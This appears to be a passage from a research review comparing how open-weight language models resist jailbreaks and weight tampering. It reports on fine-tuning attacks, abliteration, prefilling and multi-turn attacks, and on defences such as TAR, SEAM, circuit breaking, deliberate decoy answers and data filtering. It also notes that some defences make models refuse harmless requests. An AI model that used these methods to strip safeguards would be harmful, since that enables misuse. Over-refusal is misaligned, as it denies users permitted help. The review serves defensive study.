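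In a smaller experiment on refusals, tampering success was either an upper estimate of input-attack success or correlated with it, but not both. The researchers took nine published models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything, and measured compliance under the same eleven attacks. Adversarial fine-tuning beat the best of the five input attacks on all eight refusal-trained models, so it was again an upper estimate, but tampering success did not clearly correlate with input-attack success across the nine models. Tampering success did correlate well with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads its requests over several turns of conversation, but it was not usually higher, so it was not an upper estimate. Nine models are too few to settle whether either correlation is real.

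### How much the 65 models can prove

The 65 models provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. Eight versions from one training run share a method and most of their weights, so the study is closer to a comparison of eight methods than of 65 models. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their data points are not independent and say they use p-values only as a rough guide.

The measure of success may also have created some of the correlation. A version from early in training has forgotten little, so it can regain little under any attack, whereas a later version has much more to regain. This alone would make the results of different attacks correlate, even if the models did not differ in general robustness. Weighting the models by unlearning score reduces the problem but may not remove it.

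Another problem could have the opposite effect and easily hide a real correlation, since most scores are near the ceiling on one test and near the floor on the other. For seven of the eight methods in the table, tampering brought accuracy to between 57% and 71%, close to the original model's 70%. For all eight, the best input attack left accuracy between 27% and 39%, close to guessing. Recording how many fine-tuning steps it takes to reach, for example, 50% accuracy would spread the scores out more and come closer to the definition of tamper robustness as the effort tampering takes.

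Every model in the study derives from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers warn that other models may behave differently. The results may not carry over to other subjects either. The rise in a model's WMDP-Bio score after tampering was only a weak guide to its results on a separate biology test from UK AISI, except when the tampering was pruning or benign fine-tuning.

### Twenty-one models under tuned attacks

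The TAMPERBENCH survey by Hossain and colleagues covers more model families but tests only tampering. They used nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to about 8 billion weights. These included base models, post-trained models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's ability by no more than a tenth. The exception was an attack on the activations, which needed too much compute to tune this way.

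Without the cap, the settings that scored worst for safety on Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test, from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, each model's worst score was between 0.86 and 0.90. That range is so narrow that a correlation between the two properties would be hard to see, even if the models differed greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks.

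The defended models give some indirect evidence on the link. One defence, contrastive representation learning (CRL), extends circuit breaking and targets attacks through inputs and activations. Hossain and colleagues' own version of CRL cut the success rate of an automated input attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 15% to 5%. The main survey tested a CRL version of the slightly older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After benign fine-tuning, it scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious tampering, both averaged 0.85. So a defence against hostile inputs also gave some protection against accidental tampering but none against deliberate tampering, the same division that Che and colleagues found across their attacks. This evidence comes from only one defence, and the input attack was tested on a different version of Llama.

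Of the other defended models, only TAR did noticeably better than the undefended one. It lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but TAR's accuracy was still only 24% with a different grader that ignored format.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. No defence resisted the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Several were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers tuned two of them against a fine-tuning attack with few steps and mostly harmless data. Tuning one of them, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score after this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.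 Tuning can thus make a defence much better against a weak attack, but the defence may still look worthless in a test that uses a stronger one.

### Post-training and the quality of harmful answers

The survey compared base models with their post-trained versions and found opposite effects in two families. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were somewhat less harmful after tampering. The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. In the Llama 3 family, post-trained models were usually more harmful than base models, although the difference was very small in the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions.

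To find out why, Hossain and colleagues split the StrongREJECT score into its parts. The tampered Qwen3-4B refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for its base version, and when it did answer, it was slightly less specific and less convincing. For Llama 3, the scores differed mostly because of the quality of the answers. Base models often continued the user's text instead of replying to it, while post-trained models replied directly, even after tampering. The training that made Llama better at following instructions therefore also made it better at following harmful ones once its refusals were gone.

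Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base version both refused 10% of harmful requests after malicious tampering. A base model has not been through safety training, so on this measure tampering removed all the refusal behavior that post-training had added. This result fits the thin-change reading of mechanism reuse, but it does not show how widely the refusals applied before the tampering.

Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged a lower StrongREJECT score than Qwen3-8B-Base under malicious attacks (0.76 against 0.84), mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. In the same breakdown, the two models refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%, so the lower score doesn't show that the smaller model is harder to tamper with. In any comparison of StrongREJECT scores across model sizes, a less able model can look safer than it is.

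### A score for the whole attack

Most tampering tests measure a model before and after the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, object that this treats a safeguard that fails at step 50 like one that lasts 400 steps, provided both have failed by the end. They fine-tuned eleven models of up to 8 billion weights on biology text for 500 steps and tested them every 100. At each test they computed

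safety × capability

where safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this product over the course of the attack. On the scale they report, it amounts to an average over the run.

Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, came first with 0.358. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.334, higher than both the 0.6-billion version (0.277) and the 4-billion version (0.284). Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that tamper resistance "appears uncorrelated with parameter count". TAR came last with 0.145 because its general ability collapsed.

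Following a model through the whole attack is a good idea because it brings the measurement closer to the effort tampering takes. But the score hardly distinguishes a capable model with no safeguard left from one that answers at random. A model that gets 70% on WMDP-Bio and 65% on the general tests scores 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.20, while one that guesses every answer on four-choice tests scores 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Eight of the eleven models were ordinary releases with no added defence, so their "safety" mostly reflects limited biology knowledge.

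Some of the differences between models are also too small to interpret. A version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are under attack, scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Changing one routine setting of the attack moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. Dahlgren and Muhamed call the rankings stable, which is true of the models at the top and bottom of the list but not of those in the middle.

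### Model size and resistance to hostile inputs

The main evidence on how model size affects robustness to input attacks comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They worked mostly with classifiers, models that sort texts into two categories, such as spam and genuine email. The attacks added a short string of tokens to a text to make the model change its answer. With classifiers it is clear whether an attack has succeeded, and even very small models can do the task, so the researchers could compare models ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights in the Pythia family, and up to 14 billion in the Qwen2.5 family.

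Size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack that succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Howe and colleagues got a different result when they tested models with safety training. They ran the attack on post-trained Qwen2.5 chat models using harmful requests, and counted only the requests that each model refused before the attack. The attack succeeded less often on larger models. They attribute this to safety training, because their other experiments showed that larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

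In those experiments, the researchers repeatedly attacked the classifiers and trained them on the attacks that succeeded. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher.

Larger models were also better at resisting attacks that differed slightly from those in training. After training against attack strings at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness when the string came a little before the end, while smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. Models of every size failed when the string came at the beginning, so the benefit of size extended only to attacks fairly similar to the ones in training.

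Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation attack and defence require. At every model size they studied, if the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker could restore the old success rate by using less than double. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continued, very large models would eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates a long way from results on a spam classifier.

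Howe and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results on whether larger models resist attacks better. In one study of only three model sizes, testers found it somewhat harder to provoke larger models into harmful replies. But attacks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models, since the ability to learn quickly from examples can also help an attacker.

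### Model size and harmful training data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's size affects what it learns from mostly harmless fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, each on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2% were harmful. The harmful examples were compliant answers to dangerous requests in one dataset, politically slanted answers in another, and, in a third, insecure code that the model was supposed to write only when the prompt gave a certain year. They measured how much each model's harmfulness score rose after fine-tuning.

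Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the association between size and harm was statistically significant for the dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and for political slant (p = 0.022). It was also positive for the insecure code, but not significant (p = 0.129).

Google's Gemma 2 series went against the trend, with larger versions learning less harm than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues estimated about a 96% probability that this reversal was real for the dangerous requests. The large Gemma 2 models may be unusually resistant, but the researchers note that the smallest one was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which could also explain the reversal. When they excluded Gemma 2, the association with size was significant for all three datasets.

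The main result could mean that safety training is easier to remove from larger models, or it might only mean that larger models learn anything faster. To help separate these explanations, Bowen and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly models of different sizes learn harmful and harmless behaviour. The problem that Hossain and colleagues found with small models also applies here. The score for dangerous requests was StrongREJECT, which rises with the quality of an answer, so a large model could gain more points than a small one even if both lost the same share of their refusals. Subtracting the pre-fine-tuning score does not correct for this, because a model that refuses scores 0 however capable it is.

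Tests with stronger attacks show a less clear effect of model size. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on models above 8 billion weights. Under one adversarial fine-tuning attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached a StrongREJECT score of 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version 0.83, while Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81. Under a different attack, the two Qwen3 models scored about the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. The researchers do not state whether the smaller models faced exactly the same version of the attack, and the larger models' higher scores may again partly reflect better answers. They conclude only that larger models are about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones.

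### Comparing the two trends

On this evidence, larger safety-trained models tend to resist hostile inputs better than smaller ones, but they resist tampering no better, and may do worse when the harmful data is scarce. Both trends could arise because larger models learn more from each example, which makes both a developer's examples of refusal and an attacker's examples of compliance more effective. If so, the two scores would tend to diverge as models get larger.

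However, the studies in this comparison differ in almost every respect. Howe and colleagues mainly attacked classifiers with short strings of tokens, while Bowen and colleagues attacked chat models through their fine-tuning data. The only evidence linking the first of these trends to refusal of harmful requests comes from the Qwen2.5 chat models, which are a single family. Che and colleagues used both kinds of attack, but on models of one size. None of these surveys tried both kinds of attack on the same family of safety-trained models at many sizes, which a convincing test would require.

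The analyses of size also leave out the largest models. The trend for hostile inputs stops at 14 billion weights, the tuned tampering attacks at 70 billion, and the experiments with harmful data at 72 billion. GPT-3, released in 2020, is more than twice as large as the largest of these. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four of OpenAI's hosted models from 2023 and 2024 and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour from the dangerous requests, but they left these models out of their analysis of size. Applying either trend to today's most capable systems therefore means extrapolating well beyond the data in these surveys.

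## Experiments with defences built against one kind of attack

Training a defence against one threat and measuring how well it withstands the other is a more direct test than surveying whether the two kinds of robustness tend to occur together. If the protection carries over, the training must have changed something that matters for both. In most experiments so far, it has carried over little or not at all, and defences against one kind of tampering often fail against another. Protection has carried over most clearly between attacks that work through the refusal direction, and from ordinary safety training to accidental damage to the weights.

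Experimenters need to check that the model is still useful. They also need to test the same model without the defence, because a low attack success rate may be due to the original safety training.

Few researchers set out to run this test. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude jailbreaks from TAR's threat model, and Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their review of jailbreaks. Much of the evidence therefore comes from an appendix to the TAR paper and from later experiments by other groups.

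### Training against hostile inputs

People can word a jailbreak in endless ways, but the model has to process harmful content internally before it can write a harmful reply. Circuit breaking targets that processing. Developers run harmful text through both a frozen copy of the original model and the model they are training, then compare the activations. The loss on harmful text is

max(0, cos(h, h₀))

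Here h is the activations of the model in training, h₀ is the activations of the frozen copy, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On harmful text, training pushes this value towards 0, so that the text no longer produces the activations that would have led the original model to write a harmful reply. Another term penalises any distance between h and h₀ on harmless text, which preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

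The circuit-breaking loss has no term for how the model behaves after someone changes its weights. That fits Tamirisa and colleagues' results on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where the model trained with circuit breaking was the best of five against jailbreaks and the worst after fine-tuning. The defence barely reduced the model's usefulness, with its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, falling only from 8.1 to 8.0.

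The same tests included R2D2, a defence that trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when an automated attack has added text to them. Jailbreaks succeeded 25.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 78.3% afterwards. However, R2D2 uses a different base model, and without results for that model it is impossible to tell how much the defence helped before or after fine-tuning.

Latent adversarial training replaces hostile text with hostile activations. Its objective is to find weights θ that minimise

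the average over harmful requests of max L(θ, h + δ), for |δ| ≤ ε

The loss L is low when the model refuses. For each request, the training procedure searches for the activation shift δ, no larger than ε, that does most to produce a harmful reply. It then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the shift. Developers use these shifts to stand in for undiscovered jailbreaks.

Latent adversarial training could plausibly protect against tampering too, because a small change to a layer's weights can have the same effect on a given request as a small shift in the layer's input. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), who developed a targeted version of the method, reported that it made unlearned knowledge harder for a model to relearn. But in Che and colleagues' survey, adding latent adversarial training to RMU, an unlearning method, left the model with higher WMDP-Bio accuracy after tampering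 than RMU alone did. This may be partly because the training covers only activation shifts up to a size limit, ε, while fine-tuning can make much larger changes to the weights.

### Training against fine-tuning

TAR's developers include the attack in the training. In each round, the procedure fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful data for up to 64 steps and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time. The quantity to minimise is

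λ₁ × the average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR measures the harm in the attacked copy, L_retain measures any loss of ordinary ability in the original, and the two λ values set the balance between them. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much compute, so Tamirisa and colleagues calculate the correction on the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

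When the safeguard is refusal, L_TR is low if the attacked copy still prefers refusing to giving a harmful reply. When the aim is to suppress dangerous knowledge, L_TR is low if the copy remains as uncertain as possible about the next token of a hazardous text. An earlier approach trained the model to increase the attacker's prediction error. In Tamirisa and colleagues' experiments, this produced a model in which the error rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack but soon fell again. Training for uncertainty instead kept the error high throughout the simulated attack.

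A TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 35.2% on WMDP-Bio, averaged over 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 64.9% for RMU and 70.5% for the undefended model. The attacks ran for 500 steps, compared with 64 in training. However, even before any attack, TAR substantially reduced accuracy on subjects unrelated to biosecurity, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

The researchers also tested the two stages of TAR separately. The first stage installs an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, and the second runs the rounds of simulated attacks. With only the ordinary safeguard, the model scored 27.3% on WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning attacks and 61.6% afterwards. With only the simulated attacks, it scored 47.3% before and 35.5% afterwards. The model's safety before fine-tuning therefore came mainly from the ordinary safeguard, while its resistance to fine-tuning came from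 the simulated attacks. Even within one method, safe behaviour before and after fine-tuning needed separate training. The scores before fine-tuning come from plain questions rather than jailbreaks, so they do not measure resistance to hostile inputs.

SEAM, a defence by Wang and colleagues, aims to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. The gradient of a loss shows how the loss changes as each weight changes, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. If g₁ is the gradient for harmful examples and g₂ the gradient for harmless ones, a small step of size η on harmful data changes the loss on harmless data by about

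−η × (g₁ · g₂)

SEAM trains the model to minimise the cosine similarity between the gradients g₁ and g₂. If g₁ · g₂ is −3 and the learning rate η is 0.01, each step of harmful training raises the loss on harmless text by about 0.03. An attacker who trains for long enough gets a model that complies with harmful requests but has lost its general ability, which does not count as successful tampering if the model must stay useful. Two further loss terms make the model worse at predicting harmful replies and train it to refuse harmful requests.

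### Prefilling and abliteration

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against prefilling and abliteration, two attacks that involve no fine-tuning. In prefilling, the attacker writes a compliant opening for the model's reply and lets the model continue. The weights stay the same, so this is an input attack, although Xu and colleagues leave it out of their review because it relies on outside manipulation of the model's reply. Abliteration edits the weights directly to remove the refusal direction, so it is a form of tampering.

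Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives attack success rates on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The large increases all occurred under abliteration, so the main lesson is that resistance to one form of tampering, fine-tuning, does not guarantee resistance to other changes to the weights. SEAM is weak against abliteration because it only penalises attackers who train the model on harmful data, and abliteration requires no training. The defended model scored 63.0% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, before abliteration and 61.5% after it, which confirms that SEAM's penalty was not triggered.

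TAR's resistance to abliteration is less clear. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single variant chosen in advance on other requests, the success rate was 6% for TAR, hardly above the 5% without an attack, and 58% for SEAM. But in a later comparison in the same paper, with a different judge and other BeaverTails requests, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, 98% against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Their TAR versions may also be weaker than the original, because they were trained against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, and Tamirisa and colleagues had found that protection lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer.

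The prefilling results are weak evidence about hostile inputs. Prefilling raised the success rate by only 7 points for the undefended model and 4 points for each defended one, and an attack that barely affects an undefended model cannot show whether a defence works. Kuo and colleagues used one fixed opening for every request and note that a more carefully chosen one might do better.

The results for smaller models are more informative. Against SEAM, prefilling raised the success rate from 3% to 20% on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, and from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model. The same attack succeeded only 27% of the time on the undefended Qwen model, so SEAM gave that model no protection against it. TAR did much better across small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, where prefilling succeeded at most 4% of the time with TAR and 20% to 30% of the time without it. Some of this reduction may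 reflect general damage or excessive caution, since the Gemma model refused 13.5% of harmless requests with TAR and none without it.

TAR did worse on HarmBench. Without any attack, the 8-billion-weight TAR model gave harmful replies to 29% of requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model and 1% for SEAM. TAR's rate was 27% with prefilling and 33% with abliteration. The model was already unsafe before the attacks, though it would look extremely robust if judged only by how much each attack raised the rate. The abliteration figure is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives it as 77%.

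TAR also cost more in usefulness. The undefended model scored 68.0% on MMLU, SEAM 63.0% and TAR 47.4%.

### False answers after tampering

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting model untrustworthy. The defended model refuses hazardous requests while its weights are intact. After abliteration, it answers them fluently but often gets an essential detail wrong, and nothing shows which answers are false.

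Russinovich trains this behaviour by simulating abliteration while teaching the model to give false answers, known as decoys. With the simulation off, one loss term teaches the model to keep its original refusals, and another keeps its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's. A later stage samples answers from the attacked model and trains it to prefer flawed answers to usable ones. Because the training preserves the unmodified model's behaviour, it by design gives no extra protection against jailbreaks.

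In a small experiment, Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When he trained it under simulated abliteration, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies from the unmodified model and 99.98% of replies after real abliteration. When he trained it without the simulation, the figures were 78.31% before abliteration and 0.14% after. In both cases, the phrase appeared mainly when the weights were in the state in which the model had learned to write it. This may help explain why protection so often fails to carry over, though a marker phrase is much simpler than a safeguard.

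In the main results for Qwen3-14B, the defence had a large effect on one kind of tampering, abliteration, and no measurable effect on input attacks. After abliteration, 89.9% of the defended model's answers to hazardous requests kept out of training had a fatal flaw, meaning an error that would make the procedure fail, compared with 18.6% for the undefended model. When Russinovich jailbroke the defended model with prompts, it refused only 1.7% of requests, and 18.6% of its answers had a fatal flaw, compared with 20.0% for the undefended model.

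Whether this counts as tamper robustness depends on what counts as a harmful reply. On one set of requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the abliterated model scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it, so the safeguard would fail a standard test. The StrongREJECT score measures how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether it is correct. If only correct answers count as harmful, the defence increases the effort of an attack, because the attacker has to find out which answers to trust.

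That extra effort varies a lot between models. Seven of the eight models that Russinovich tested met his criteria, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of answers after abliteration. On a set of 24 requests, combining 64 answers per request produced a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of requests with Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on hazardous answers from another model cut its rate of fatal flaws from 83.4% to 29.5%. The defence also requires the developer never to publish the original model, because an attacker could use it instead.

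False answers also carry risks. Someone who innocently downloads a modified version might believe them, and a wrong answer to a dangerous question isn't necessarily safe. In an audit, Russinovich found a potential increase in hazard in 6.9% of outputs from defended models, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended ones.

### Evidence that protection can carry over

Some attacks on inputs and weights have the same internal effect, and a defence against that effect could help with both. ReFAT trains a model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed from its activations. This is meant to imitate jailbreaks, which the ReFAT paper found to work by suppressing that direction. Abliteration removes the same direction by changing the weights, so the training could also help against it.

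Kuo and colleagues provide a test of this idea with a defence against tampering, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART simulates abliteration at the layer where it would most increase the likelihood of harmful replies, then adjusts the weights so that the edited model becomes worse at producing them. On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART cut the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. It also cut that of prefilling from 20% to 5%, although its training involved no prefilling.

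General caution may account for some of this. With ART, the Gemma model answered none of the harmful requests when there was no attack, down from 6%, but it also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

ART's protection against abliteration did not extend to fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but the rate after a fine-tuning attack was 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without it. Che and colleagues found broadly the same division in their survey, where adversarial fine-tuning stood apart from input attacks and milder kinds of tampering. In the ART test, the success rate of fine-tuning was 50.4% with TAR and 43.0% with TAR and ART together, so combining defences may work better than relying on one for both threats.

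Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed another common cause in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which would make a model vulnerable to both prefilling and fine-tuning. Training a model to return to a refusal after a harmful reply had begun made it more resistant to several input attacks. To protect against fine-tuning, they proposed a separate measure that limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens. This requires control over the fine-tuning, which a developer has with a hosted model but loses after releasing the weights. So even if the two vulnerabilities share a cause, one remedy won't necessarily fix both.

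There is better evidence that defences carry over to accidental damage. *Aligned but Fragile* tested how quantization and random noise in a model's weights or activations affect its safe behaviour. Quantizing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 4-bit weights and activations raised its rate of harmful replies on HarmBench from 10.7% to 25.7%. After 100 more steps of ordinary safety training, which was not designed to prepare the model for quantization, the rates fell to 6.7% before quantization and 14.7% after it.

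However, most of that improvement may come from a lower rate of harmful replies before quantization. Quantization multiplied the rate by 2.4 before the extra training and by 2.2 after it, so the safeguard remained almost as fragile in relative terms.

The researchers then applied a refinement aimed at fragility itself. At each step, it shifts the weights by a small random amount in one direction and then in the opposite direction, and compares the loss L at the two points. If v is the random direction and β the size of the shift, the estimated gradient is

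[L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

This is called zeroth-order optimization because it uses only loss values and does not calculate the gradient directly. It favours weights whose neighbours are also safe. After this refinement, the model's general ability had hardly changed, and its rate of harmful replies was 7.0% before quantization and 12.3% after it. The refinement therefore made the safeguard less fragile without making the intact model safer. In a separate comparison, ten of these steps improved robustness more than ten further steps of ordinary safety training, so the gain did not come just from training for longer.

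None of this shows that the model would resist an attacker, because the experiments did not include fine-tuning or jailbreaks.

### What happens when researchers retest a defence

Claims of tamper resistance often weaken when other researchers examine them. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) warned that such defences are very difficult to test and can easily look more durable than they are. One of their examples was TAR, a defence by Tamirisa and colleagues, who revised their paper in response.

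Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the result of a 1,000-step attack on TAR varied with the order of the attacker's training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy with their own tests to a software library that had replaced their random seeds with a default, so their test attacks had used only orders already used in training the defence. After they corrected the error, TAR still protected the model consistently for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but unpredictably beyond that.

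The first version of TAR also had a weakness to hostile inputs. The developers used supposedly harmless data to preserve the model's abilities, but that data contained a good deal of hazardous text. After they cleaned it and trained new models, the weakness disappeared. A model can therefore be published as tamper-resistant while having an unnoticed weakness to prompts, particularly when its developers regard jailbreaks as out of scope.

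TAR's protection was also uneven across fine-tuning attacks. One two-stage attack restored WMDP-Bio accuracy to 58.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues left it out of the attacks simulated in training. When they included a short version, accuracy after the full attack was 29.7%. They reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but it also means that a new attack may work until someone adds it to the training.

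Defences against abliteration have had similar trouble. Russinovich describes an earlier defence, decoy direction optimization, that plants a false signal in the activations so that an attacker removes the wrong direction. Attackers' success rate returned to 65% once they adapted to it. For Fool's Gold, he therefore worked out a new attack on each defended model and strengthened any attack that failed to remove refusals. He did not test the adaptive fine-tuning attacks that had defeated earlier tamper-resistance defences.

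### Results by defence

In the table, the figure in brackets is for the same model without the defence. Percentages are attack success rates unless labelled otherwise. The tests differ, so figures can be compared within a cell but not between rows.

| Defence | Threat in training | Result against inputs | Result against tampering | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks: 1.4% (14.7%) | Fine-tuning: 84.8% (72.5%) | MT-Bench: 8.0 (8.1) |
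| Latent adversarial training, added to RMU | Shifts in activations | WMDP-Bio accuracy: 39% (34%) | WMDP-Bio accuracy: 64% (57%) | No loss in conversation quality |
| TAR | Fine-tuning | Jailbreaks: 31.4% (14.7%) | Fine-tuning: 63.9% (72.5%) | MT-Bench: 6.3 (8.1) |
| SEAM | Fine-tuning | Prefilling: 6% (20%) | Fine-tuning: 73.4% (76.6%); abliteration: 73% (85%) | MMLU: 63.0% (68.0%) |
| ART | Abliteration | Prefilling, Gemma: 5% (20%) | Abliteration, Gemma: 49% (93%); fine-tuning, Llama: 76.8% (76.6%) | Harmless requests refused, Gemma: 11% (0%) |
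| Fool's Gold, Qwen3-14B | Abliteration | Fatally flawed answers after jailbreaks: 18.6% (20.0%) | Fatally flawed answers after abliteration: 89.9% (18.6%) | Mathematics unchanged; accuracy on laboratory protocols 2 to 4 points lower |
| Zeroth-order refinement | Random changes to weights | Plain requests only: 7.0% (6.7%) | Quantization: 12.3% (14.7%) | General accuracy: 66.6% (66.5%) |

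## Experiments that remove knowledge before training instead of teaching refusal

Most defences tested so far leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and try to stop people from extracting it. Developers can instead use data filtering, which removes text on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data so that the model doesn't learn it. Filtered models have resisted tampering much better than models with safeguards added after training, but filtering gives little protection once a user pastes the missing information into the prompt.

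### Training a model without dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered to remove text on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

The full filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains two or more terms from a blocklist of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 relevant papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this stage without further review. A small classifier then evaluates the flagged documents and rejects those that look dangerous. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the training compute.

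The researchers focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every document the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. That excludes about 8% of the documents in pretraining and 9% in the final phase, when the model trains on more instructional and specialised text. The weak filter adds the classifier in the final phase, so it removes only about 5% of the documents in that phase.

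A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other language models had answered from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model doesn't see the options, and the option it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
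|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their general ability did not suffer. However, the unfiltered model did not have much knowledge to remove, because the researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full benchmark. The post-trained Llama 3.1 8B scores 72% on the same benchmark.

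### Fine-tuning and supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues tampered with the models by fine-tuning them on the biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking. The researchers ended the test at 10,000 steps, after two passes through the papers, so that number is not a known breaking point.

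Benign fine-tuning produced a clearer contrast. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken models dangerous biology, so the knowledge must already have been in their weights.

An attack of 10,000 steps is not large, since it took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create. But that sum includes the expert-written questions, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker might collect similar text for much less. Text that explains how to make a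 weapon would be harder to find.

The researchers then supplied the missing information in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and tested each model with and without the relevant abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well, but models with circuit breaking still did badly. Filtering therefore withstood fine-tuning but did not stop models from using information in the prompt, whereas circuit breaking limited that use but did not withstand fine-tuning.

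Models with both defences resisted each of these attacks separately. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

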